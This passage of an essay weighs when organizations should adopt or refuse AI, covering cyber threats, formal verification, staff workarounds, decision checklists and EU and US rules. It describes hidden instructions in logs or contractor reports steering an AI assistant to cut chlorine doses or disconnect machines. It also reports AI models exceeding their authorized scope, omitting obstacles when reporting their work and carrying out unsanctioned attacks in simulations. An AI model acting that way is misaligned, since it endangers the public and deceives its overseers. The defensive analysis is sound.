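The threat has grown. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, summarizes Microsoft's annual security report, which found that AI had cut some steps after a break-in, such as finding passwords and moving between computers, from days to minutes. Attackers got in through flaws in public-facing applications in 24% of incidents in 2026, up from 15% in 2025. Phishing rose from 7% to 23%, while incidents attributed to social engineering fell from 15% to 7%. Phishing is normally a kind of social engineering, so part of the change may come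 from how Microsoft sorts its cases. Together the two categories rose from 22% to 30%.

The security company CrowdStrike says that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). CrowdStrike sells defenses, and its count also depends on how often investigators recognize that an attacker used AI. Anthropic expects powerful language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, but accepts that attackers might gain more in the short term.

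AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and easier. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports the same pattern in research released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Aspen Digital's *Cybersecurity in a Post Mythos World* (2026) argues that the basics of securing a network have not changed, although attackers now need far less skill. Microsoft traces most of what its own testers exploit to accounts with too much permanent access, a problem much older than AI.

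An organization can fix much of this without AI. Microsoft recommends phishing-resistant logins and tighter limits on administrators' accounts, along with AI-based defenses. The Stack's *Command Line* describes a paper in which prominent security leaders call dividing a network into segments the primary control for limiting damage, now that AI finds more exploitable flaws. Steffenson, a manager at Idaho National Laboratory, writes that people connected power grids, water systems and hospitals for efficiency and put off dealing with the security trade-offs for decades. By that account, the most damaging delay was in security work, which a hospital can do now whatever it decides about AI.

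### Would adopting AI close the gap?

Attackers' progress raises the risk for organizations whether or not they adopt AI, so it doesn't by itself show that an organization should adopt it. The decision depends on how much a particular system would change that risk.

Suppose a hospital faces a 4% chance of a serious network break-in each year, and better attackers double it to 8%. An AI system that monitors the network would prevent a quarter of these break-ins, so it now reduces the risk by 2 percentage points instead of 1. However, an attacker might take over the system itself. If that risk also doubles, from 0.5 points to 1, the system's net benefit still rises from 0.5 points to 1, so in this case Mussington is right that waiting has become more dangerous.

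Now suppose the hospital is considering an AI assistant that drafts letters, with the same access but no defensive use. As attackers improve, the risk it adds doubles from 0.5 points to 1, which makes it a worse purchase. Microsoft's report describes how an attacker who takes over an AI agent inherits the trust and access that other systems give it. The same worsening threat can therefore justify adopting one AI system quickly and refusing another.

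There is little evidence on whether late adopters have suffered more attacks. Microsoft breaks attacks down by sector and country, with government receiving 27%, IT companies 17%, and research and academia 14%. These figures show which targets attract attackers, but not whether AI helped a target resist. A proper test would compare successful break-ins at similar organizations, with similar security budgets, that did and did not use AI for defense. The closest evidence is IBM's finding that breaches cost less at companies using AI in their security work, but those companies may have had better security anyway.

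Early access to strong models has a better record. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected companies through Project Glasswing so that defenders could fix flaws first. According to Steffenson, the model found thousands of serious flaws. Mussington reports in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in a test on the Firefox browser, compared with two for the previous model.

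But the head start may have been short. Mussington describes researchers who used several connected copies of a mid-tier open-weight model to search Google's Chrome browser. They found ten unknown flaws, all of which Google confirmed. flyingpenguin (2026), a brief skeptical of Anthropic, reports that all eight open-weight models tested reproduced a detection from the launch, one of them at $0.11 per million tokens. It adds that Cisco, a Glasswing partner, ran six frontier models over 1.8 billion lines of code and found that its results did not depend on Mythos. Recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it first, so the eight models were not necessarily equal to Mythos. Still, if capable models become cheap this quickly, attackers will soon have them, and so will defenders who waited. Missing early access would then do less harm than never using AI to look for flaws.

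Organizations that refuse AI also get some of its benefits. When a browser maker uses AI to find a flaw and releases a fix, a hospital that doesn't use AI gets the fix by installing the update. The hospital has to install it promptly, because the update can also show attackers where the flaw was.

Installing fixes can be harder than finding flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that AI has made flaws much easier to find, while the capacity to check and deploy fixes has hardly grown. Suppose a hospital's IT staff can test and install 40 updates a month, and suppliers used to release 40. If AI helps suppliers find twice as many flaws and they release 80 updates a month, the hospital will have a backlog of 240 after six months. An AI scanner that finds more flaws would help little unless it also helped staff choose the urgent ones, and hiring someone to install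 updates might help more.

Speed is the best argument for letting AI act as well as advise. If an intruder can take over a ward's computers in ten minutes and the engineer on call needs thirty to respond, an AI system that waits for approval will be too late. Mussington's first safeguard, which requires human judgement before consequential action, conflicts with the need to respond this quickly. A hospital could let the AI disconnect an office computer without approval, but never a ventilator. It could also divide the network beforehand, so that an intruder can reach only a small part of it in ten minutes even if nobody responds.

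### Expertise and influence

Mussington's second mechanism is plausible. Nebraska Medicine's experience with other AI tools probably helped it judge its cancer-registry pilot. An organization that has never tested an AI system may refuse a good one or accept a bad one.

But staff don't have to learn on the system that could do the most harm. A water company that refuses to let AI run its pumps can use it to search old maintenance reports, where a mistake wastes a few hours. Its engineers would learn how the AI fails and how easily they come to trust it. They would learn less about how it behaves around pumps, but they could study that by giving it recorded sensor data. Using AI can also erode expertise, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. Engineers who rely on AI to spot leaks may get worse at spotting them, even as they get better at operating the AI.

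Some of the organizations at greatest risk can't build this expertise. In the HSToday article, Mussington writes that small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals often have no security team capable of running advanced AI defenses. None was a launch partner in Glasswing, which started with large American companies and organizations such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. flyingpenguin reports that Anthropic later widened the program to about 150 organizations. A small utility told to adopt AI faster would probably buy a system that nobody on its staff could check, which is the ungoverned adoption Mussington opposes. Mussington proposes that federal agencies bring these operators into the program, so the obstacle is at least partly outside their control.

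The evidence for the third mechanism, lost influence over standards, is thinner. A large hospital group that uses AI will have practical experience to bring to a standards committee, but a small clinic is unlikely to shape the rules whether or not it buys an alert tool. Organizations can also influence standards without using AI in their work. The hospitals near Boston that ran Epic's sepsis model without showing its alerts to clinicians produced evidence that regulators could use. A company that tests a system, refuses it and publishes its reasons probably gives a committee more useful evidence than a company that adopts the system without measuring the results.

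The danger is greater if every cautious organization stays away from the meetings where rules for AI are written, because suppliers and enthusiasts would then write the rules. An organization that refuses AI can reduce that danger by sending an engineer or paying its trade association to attend, which costs much less than running a system it considers unsafe.

### Using AI without putting it in the running system

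An organization can use AI to make its equipment safer without letting AI operate the equipment. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a good example, in which Anthropic and a company called Theorem used the model Claude to prove that programs built from 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions.

Programmers normally look for such crashes by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs. Fuzzing can't try every input, because even a 100-byte input can take more values than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Formal verification* instead uses a mathematical proof to cover every input, but it used to take experts years. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic.

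The project worked in four steps:

1. The researchers started from fuzzing tests that already existed for the libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project.
2. They turned each test into a precise claim about the compiled program. The claim was that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program would finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the claim.
4. A separate program, the proof checker Rocq, checked every step of the proof.

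The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured data files.

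Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. Once a proof passes, Claude has no further part in the program and no authority in the running system. If a hospital runs one of these libraries, the library contains no language model for an attacker to hijack with a hidden instruction. The hospital also needs no analog fallback for the AI, because the library would keep working if Anthropic closed.

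AI that monitors a live network has to read messages and logs, which an intruder can write to, and it may have the power to disconnect machines. An intruder could hide an instruction in a log entry that makes the AI disconnect the wrong machines. A hospital can have good reason to refuse this system, or limit what it can do, even if it accepts AI-checked software.

The proofs assume that each program runs as a single thread on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't cover faults that arise when several threads run together, when a program loads other code as it runs, or when the hardware misbehaves. Most office computers and servers use other processors, which run a different compiled version of the program. A program can also give the wrong answer without crashing. The project addressed this in one case, where Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of the compression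 software zlib follows its published standard.

Tolmach and Klaus point out in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so the hard part is now deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but a separate case illustrates their point. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in the language Lean. The programmer found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program ran on. Operators should therefore still test proved software and keep it away from equipment it doesn't need to reach.

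Even so, such projects weaken the claim that an organization must adopt AI or fall behind. Most organizations could benefit just by asking whether their software suppliers use AI to find flaws, and by installing the fixes.

### When staff use AI anyway

Refusal can also add risk if staff ignore it. Suppose a hospital bans AI for drafting patient letters, but some doctors keep using a chatbot on their own phones. The hospital then has no contract covering the data, no record of what they pasted and no way to correct a bad letter before it goes out. An approved tool could provide all three safeguards.

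A ban can still be safer if enough people obey it, because an approved tool lowers the risk for each user but can increase the number of users. Suppose 10 doctors at a hospital keep using their own chatbots after a ban, and each has a 5% chance a year of leaking patient data. The hospital can expect 0.5 leaks a year. If it instead approves a tool with a 0.5% chance a year of a leak per user, 60 doctors might use it while two keep using their own chatbots. The hospital can then expect 0.3 leaks from the approved tool and 0.1 from the others, or 0.4 in all, so approving the tool is slightly safer. But if only six doctors had kept using their own chatbots after the ban, the hospital could have expected 0.3 leaks, and the ban would have been safer.

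Official statistics give only a rough idea of how common unapproved use is. In the US Census Bureau survey, more firms had workers using AI than had adopted it. Some of that gap must come from staff using AI on their own initiative, but a firm that hasn't adopted AI may have no rule against it, so the gap doesn't measure how often people break bans. Staff also have a reason to deny breaking rules in surveys. An employer can check its network for connections to AI services, but this misses phones that use their own data connection.

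It is also uncertain whether approved tools reduce unapproved use. Samsung and the US House of Representatives both introduced an approved tool after a ban, but that doesn't show that staff stopped using other tools. An approved tool is most likely to replace unapproved ones if it does the job about as well as what people have at home. If doctors use a chatbot to shorten letters and the hospital gives them a tool that only checks spelling, they will probably keep using the chatbot.

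Banning AI for paperwork is more likely to lead to unapproved use than refusing it in a control room, because an employee can paste a letter into a chatbot more easily than connect one to a boiler. Control room staff could still ask a chatbot which valve to close during an emergency. A plant that refuses AI in its control room should tell staff that the rule also covers advice, and give them an emergency manual that is quicker to use than a chatbot on a phone.

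### When delay is costly and when it is cheap

The table lists the features that most affect the cost of delay. They can point in different directions for the same system.

| Feature | Delay tends to be costly | Delay tends to be cheap |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI would do | Find or fix weaknesses that attackers can already exploit | Save some time, while giving attackers another way in |
| Replaced process | Already harms people or misses many cases | Works well, and the organization has measured it |
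| Other remedies | The organization has already done the basic security work | Better logins, separate networks or overdue updates would remove more risk |
| Learning | The organization can learn more only by trying the system | Results from a trial or independent test will arrive on a known date |
| Staff behavior | Many would use their own AI tools instead | Staff can't do the task with a personal tool |

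A breast-screening program that has two experienced radiologists read every mammogram can miss cancers by delaying AI, even if nobody ever attacks it, because the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI. A company that maintains a widely used software library also has a strong reason to hurry, because attackers can already search its public code for flaws with cheap models. The company can use AI to look for those flaws without putting AI into the library.

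A waterworks with a reliable pump controller can usually wait before letting AI run the pumps. Mussington reported around May 2026 that leading models completed an average of only 1.3 of the 7 steps in realistic attacks on industrial control systems. That gives operators some time, although the figure is already old for a field moving this fast. Mussington expects the gap to close and suggests that an average of 4 steps should trigger stronger defenses. The waterworks could review its own defenses when models reach that average, but it should not wait until then to take its pump controllers off the internet.

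## How can an organization tell a sound refusal from fear?

A waterworks may have good reason to keep AI away from its pumps, but its managers might also refuse just because the idea frightens them. The decision would look the same to an outsider. People often turn down machines that would have helped them, so an organization that refuses AI should check its reasons.

### Rejecting automation that works

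*Humans and Automation* (1997), by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, defines *disuse* as neglecting automation that could help and *misuse* as relying on it too much. Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse. In January 1987, the crew of three linked Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal near Baltimore into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died. Investigators found that someone had muted the cab's warning whistle with tape.

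*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing a machine make mistakes makes people less willing to use it, even when it does better than they do. The task in the first experiment was to predict how well business students had done, based on their admissions data. Some participants first watched a statistical model make practice forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

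The model was more accurate on average. About two thirds of the participants who had not seen it make forecasts chose it, but only about a quarter of those who had. People who had seen only their own mistakes were as willing to choose the model as people who had seen no forecasts. Even participants who had watched the model outperform them were less willing to choose it. In the paper's later experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after both made the same mistake.

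Later work suggests that people don't simply dislike algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical numerical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants generally followed the advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. This fits fairly well with Dietvorst's earlier finding, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen theirs fail also chose it. In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

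Managers are likely to see an AI system make mistakes, which is what put those participants off. For example, a leak detector might miss a leak during a vendor's demonstration to the board, when nobody has ever counted how many leaks the repair crews miss. However, the experimenters knew that their model was better, and an organization usually doesn't know this about a product, so it can't dismiss a refusal as aversion until it has compared the product with its current method. One mistake can also be good evidence if it reveals a kind of failure that nobody expected. A hospital learns little when an alert tool misses a mild case of sepsis, but if the tool recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, the hospital learns that it can make a fatal error.

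### Pressure to adopt and to keep going

Imitation also pushes organizations toward AI, as with the British transport business that adopted it because everyone seemed to be using it. Copying can be sensible when rivals know something, but if one firm tests a system and nine others copy it, an eleventh has evidence from only one firm. Chappidi and Singh describe an interview study by Kawakami and colleagues, which found that pressure from outside organizations also strongly influenced American public agencies' decisions about AI tools.

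In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told staff that teams asking for more people must first show why AI can't do the work. Under that rule, managers have to justify hiring someone, but they don't have to justify using AI instead.

People also continue projects because of money already spent, although that money is gone either way. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, when a competitor had just begun selling a faster and cheaper one. When told that the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 85% of participants would pay to finish it, compared with only 17% who would fund the same plane when the question didn't mention any earlier spending.

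Companies seem to behave similarly. CIO Dive reports a survey of 700 senior business leaders by Emergn, a consultancy. Only 30% said that stopping an underperforming AI or "transformation" project was normal practice in their organization, and nearly half said that projects usually stop only after a lot of time and money has been spent. Almost a quarter said senior leaders were reluctant to admit that an AI project had failed. More than one in five said that status reports made projects look better than they were, so the people who could stop a project may not learn that they should.

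Emergn sells advice on managing such projects, which gives it a reason to find that clients manage them badly. Its survey also mixes AI with other projects. The survey could be consistent with S&P Global's finding that companies scrap many AI projects before production, since those companies may still be scrapping them late.

### Five questions about a refusal

An organization can test its own refusal by asking five questions:

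1. What exactly could go wrong, and who would it hurt?
2. How often does the same harm, or a worse one, happen in the replaced process?
3. Would the organization accept the same mistake from a person?
4. Does the refusal cover only the uses that carry the risk?
5. What would change the decision, and when will someone look at it again?

Suppose a vendor offers a water utility an AI control assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads sensor data, alarms and contractors' maintenance reports, answers operators' questions, and can change pump speeds and the chlorine dose. The vendor expects it to save $120,000 a year. The table shows two ways the utility could refuse it.

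| Question | Refusal from fear | Sound refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | "AI is unpredictable, and water is too important." | Someone hides an instruction in a contractor's report, and the assistant cuts the chlorine dose, so bacteria reach customers. |
| What happens now? | Nobody has looked. | Six dosing errors in five years. A separate sensor caught each one within half an hour. |
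| Is there one standard? | The assistant gave three wrong answers in a demonstration. | Staff put 200 past alarms to the assistant and to operators, and counted the dangerous answers from each. |
| How wide is the refusal? | No AI anywhere in the utility. | The assistant may not change pumps or doses. Operators may try a version that can only read data. |
| What would change it? | "When the technology is mature." | Equipment that keeps the dose within safe limits whatever the assistant does, and a year of good results. Review on March 1, 2028. |

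Both refusals keep the assistant away from the chlorine, and both might turn out well. But a manager who inherits the first one can't tell whether the reasons still apply, and an operator who disagrees with it has nothing specific to challenge.

Suppose the assistant gave dangerous answers to four of the 200 alarms and the operators to seven. Those numbers are too small to prove that the assistant is better, but the utility can't reasonably refuse it for making mistakes. The utility can still deny it control of the chlorine because of the possible attack. A caller who wanted an operator to cut the dose would have to persuade someone who knows what chlorine is for, while the assistant might follow a hidden instruction within seconds. The utility would apply the same standard to a person, because it would also refuse to employ an operator who obeyed notes from strangers.

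The utility should also write down how much the refusal costs. If the read-only version saves $40,000 a year, keeping the assistant away from the controls costs $80,000. A hidden instruction could still distort the read-only version's advice, so operators should check that advice against the gauges before acting.

Frightened managers could answer all five questions convincingly, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do. As a check, an organization can have a colleague who favors the system write the case for it. It can also ask the same questions of anyone who proposes adopting AI. If it asks them only of people who say no, it has made adoption the default, much as Shopify did.

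Vague worries can also be right. Nurses in Michigan complained about the Epic sepsis alerts before anyone had counted them, and the hospital would have been slower to act if it had required the nurses to produce figures first. The managers who investigate a concern should have to answer the five questions, not the staff who raise it.

### Procedures for saying no

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, gives organizations several points at which to decline or stop an AI system. It is voluntary and covers any kind of organization. Applied to the water utility, its main provisions work as follows:

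- Before buying, the utility studies the assistant's purpose, setting and likely effects, and then makes an initial "go/no-go" decision. It also considers workable alternatives that don't use AI, such as a better conventional controller.
- After testing, it decides whether the assistant does what it is meant to do and whether to go ahead (the provision numbered Manage 1.1).
- While the assistant is running, named people have the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" it if it behaves in ways that don't fit its intended use (Manage 2.4).
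- When the utility retires the assistant, it follows a procedure that doesn't create new risks (Govern 1.7). It would have to cancel the vendor's remote access, for example, and check that operators can manage without the assistant.

The framework also advises organizations to safely stop developing or using a system when severe harm is happening or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the risk. But each organization sets its own tolerance for risk, so a utility could follow every provision and still accept a danger that its customers would not. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Those topics have little to do with the provisions on stopping, but an organization that copies the provisions into its own policy should check them against the latest version.

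Public agencies have a more detailed aid for the first decision, *The Situate AI Guidebook*, which Kawakami and colleagues (2024) developed with leaders, AI developers and frontline workers at four American agencies, and with three community advocacy groups. It provides questions for a group to discuss before an agency commits to an AI proposal. The questions cover the system's goals and intended use, social and legal considerations, the limits of the data and the model, and how the agency would govern the system.

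A conversation like this brings in people who know things the managers don't. At the water utility, a night operator could point out that contractors' reports arrive by email from personal accounts, which makes the hidden instruction much easier to plant. An agency can use the guidebook and still ignore what it hears, though, and the 2024 paper describes the guidebook's design, not whether agencies that use it make better decisions. Even a basic procedure would be new to many organizations, since most of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed knew of no formal process for stopping a project.

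### Switching AI off for some cases

Selective disengagement can let an organization avoid choosing between using an AI system everywhere and refusing it altogether. Bhatt and Sargeant propose building the rule for when to disengage into the system, so that the decision doesn't depend on each employee's judgement, and they describe three kinds of trigger.

One trigger for withholding AI is the system's own performance. An organization can hide the AI's answer when a case looks unlike the data the system learned from, or when the system is very uncertain. Another trigger is the user's expertise. A hospital might give junior doctors more help from AI than senior ones, although Bhatt and Sargeant add that experienced doctors may also need a push to look at its predictions, to counter overconfidence. The third trigger is the setting, including professional rules and the law. A law firm could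 allow a chatbot for internal research but not for messages to clients.

A simple calculation shows how to set a threshold for uncertainty. Suppose the water utility uses AI to look for cracks in video from inside its pipes. An inspector classifies 90% of clips correctly and costs $30 a clip, and a wrong classification costs $1,000 on average. If the AI is right with probability *p*, sending a clip to the inspector is worthwhile when

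(0.90 − *p*) × $1,000 > $30

which means when *p* is below 0.87. The utility would let the AI classify the clips on which it is at least 87% confident and send the rest to the inspector.

This works only if the AI's confidence is *well calibrated*, that is, if it is right on about 87% of the clips it rates at 87%. It also assumes that the inspector does as well on the difficult clips as on the rest. If the inspector gets only 75% of the difficult clips right, the threshold falls to 0.72. An inspector who sees only difficult clips may also gradually become worse at recognizing an ordinary pipe.

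Bhatt and Sargeant discuss other limits. The people involved may want different amounts of AI, as when a hospital favors a tool for its efficiency and an insurer worries about the cost of overuse. Giving some employees access and denying it to others can also be unfair. In such cases they suggest a softer measure, such as a warning that the system is uncertain and that someone should review the case by hand. They propose these rules but don't test them.

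Rules based on uncertainty also do little against an attacker. A language model that follows a hidden instruction may show no uncertainty, so the water utility could not protect its chlorine by switching off the assistant whenever uncertainty was high.

### A threshold set in advance

An organization can guard against both fear and sunk costs by deciding in advance what results would lead it to stop a project. Alex Adamopoulos, Emergn's chief executive, told CIO Dive that before funding a project, managers should be able to say what it is meant to prove, what would show that it is working and what would make them stop.

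OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which covered staying within its authorized scope and reporting its work accurately to users (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

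By the five questions, this was a fairly sound refusal. OpenAI named the failures and compared the model with the one it would have replaced. It also kept the refusal narrow. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to build later versions from the same base model while it works on the faults. Jain also acknowledged that caution can have a downside, describing a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

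It is less clear that OpenAI had set the threshold in advance, though it did have a written one for a different danger. Its Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then concluded that the model had reached it, so the company needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it.

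For GPT-6.1 Astra, the news reports give no figure for the bar on deception or scope, and Kanchwala notes that the Journal did not say which two evaluations the model had done worse on. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Without a figure for the bar, outsiders can't tell whether the new model was much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect or OpenAI accepted something close to what it had rejected two months earlier.

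Jackson thinks OpenAI made a good decision but should not be the one deciding, because it has strong financial reasons to release its best model and its competitors may be less careful. Holding back GPT-6.1 also left customers with GPT-6 Astra. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

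Most organizations buy AI and can't retrain a model that falls short, but they can set a more precise threshold than OpenAI published. The water utility could require fewer than two dangerous recommendations per 1,000 alarms before it reconsiders letting the assistant control anything. If the assistant handled 1,500 alarms without making a dangerous recommendation, the utility could be 95% confident that the rate was below that threshold. At five alarms a day, this would take about ten months, so the one-year trial is long enough.

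The utility also needs an engineer to judge which recommendations were dangerous without knowing whether each came from the assistant or an operator. It should record any later change to the threshold, with the reason, before it sees the next results. It should also decide what happens if the trial falls behind and the figures aren't ready by March 1, 2028. The safest default is to keep the assistant read-only, because otherwise a missed deadline could give it control of the chlorine.

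## How should law and oversight treat opting out?

A water utility can legally keep an AI assistant away from its chlorine. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that organizations must use AI. The law matters more once a system is running, because regulators can require an organization to stop using it. It also matters more once somebody gets hurt, because a court may consider whether the organization was right to use AI or to do without it. Most of the rules are new, and officials changed several of them in 2026.

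### Stopping a high-risk system in the European Union

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems. These include software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits, and AI in medical devices that need outside approval. The sepsis alert tool would probably count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires vendors to supply systems in a way that lets the person overseeing them decide not to use them "in any particular situation," or disregard, override or reverse their output. That person must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. For an alert tool, a safe halt might be a message telling nurses that alerts are off. A system that sets drug doses would need to do more, such as return to the last dose a doctor approved.

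Article 26 binds the organization that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must give the job of overseeing the tool to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It then has to act when something looks wrong:

1. The hospital monitors the tool as the vendor's instructions describe.
2. If it has reason to think that the tool may be dangerous even when staff follow those instructions, it tells the vendor or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay.
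3. It suspends use of the tool.

The hospital doesn't have to prove that the tool has harmed anyone. But the Act takes its definition of danger from product safety law, which requires a risk beyond what is reasonable for the product's purpose. A few missed cases of sepsis would not be enough, since every detection method misses some.

Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to be able to work without the tool. If its nurses can no longer use paper charts, suspending the tool could leave patients with no check. Managers in that position have a motive not to look for problems, so the duty to suspend will work best if the hospital has kept a usable fallback.

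None of this is binding yet. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national inspection bodies were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital could therefore run an old alert tool for years without any duty under the Act to suspend it.

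The same regulation narrows which systems count as safety components. Under it, a system has no safety function if its vendor intends it only to improve performance, save labor or add convenience. A vendor could argue that software for cutting a water company's electricity bill is outside the high-risk rules, even if a fault in it could affect the water supply.

### The US memorandum that pushes both ways

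In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should use AI. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), tells agencies to "lean forward" on adoption and gave large ones 180 days to write a strategy for it. Each agency has a chief AI officer, and the White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates."

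The memorandum also requires agencies to "safely discontinue" high-impact uses of AI that don't meet minimum safeguards. It calls AI *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, continued monitoring, trained operators and a way for people to appeal, and agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put them in place.

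One of the safeguards is close to a fair test of whether to use AI at all. Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must write an assessment that compares the system with the existing process and considers the effects on people's rights "of using or not using AI." Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. An agency that never proposes a system doesn't have to write an assessment, so it can refuse AI without making the same comparison.

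The memorandum has large gaps. It doesn't cover national security systems or software that only follows rules written by people, so a formula like the one Arkansas used for home care would probably be exempt even if a federal agency ran it. It creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a non-compliant system can't use the memorandum to make the agency stop. An agency can also keep a system that doesn't meet every safeguard if its chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing, for example because meeting it would increase risk overall. Small, short pilots are exempt, and the agency can decide that a use was not high-impact after all.

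### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies how they had met the April deadline for AI risk management. The table shows some of the results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The last row comes from FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which covers the inventory the department published in July.

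| Agency | What it did about high-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or ended every use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 uses in operation; retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; kept one whose independent review was unfinished |
| State | Retired one pilot; kept two uses without describing any way to appeal |
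| Energy | Relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system; kept one use that did not yet meet every requirement |
| Homeland Security | Reported most safeguards about three months late; relabeled some uses, moved one back to a pilot and retired others |

The deadline did make agencies stop some systems, which is more than most rules on AI have achieved. But relabeling a system takes less work than testing it, and outsiders can't easily check whether the new label is right. An office search tool may well have been mislabeled to begin with, but Homeland Security's changes are harder to accept. Its border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers, gave no reason, and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified a license plate reader as a pilot,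 although the department had listed the tool as operational since September 2025. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact and requires agencies to publish a justification when they decide that one of them isn't.

Later guidance has made relabeling easier. In August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, told agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the decision is based on the official's own judgement. OPM's chief information officer wrote that some agencies had been "overly cautious." Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job without formally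 making the decision.

Anex-Ries has the better argument, given how people respond to AI advice. In the breast-imaging experiment, trainee doctors abandoned one in five of their correct decisions to follow a wrong AI estimate. An official who reads an AI summary of each applicant may wrongly believe their judgement is independent. But OPM is right that some agencies had probably misread the rule, and it reminded them that labelling a tool high-impact doesn't prohibit its use.

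The shift also affects withdrawals. ICE retired its résumé-screening tool, which it had labeled high-impact, within about six months of introducing it. Under OPM's reading, an agency could now introduce a similar tool without the minimum safeguards.

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses of AI. In September its inspector general recommended that it classify such uses better and set up an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). An agency's duty to stop using an AI system depends on whether the system is labeled high-impact, so an independent check of those labels would probably do more for safety than another deadline.

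### When using AI is careless

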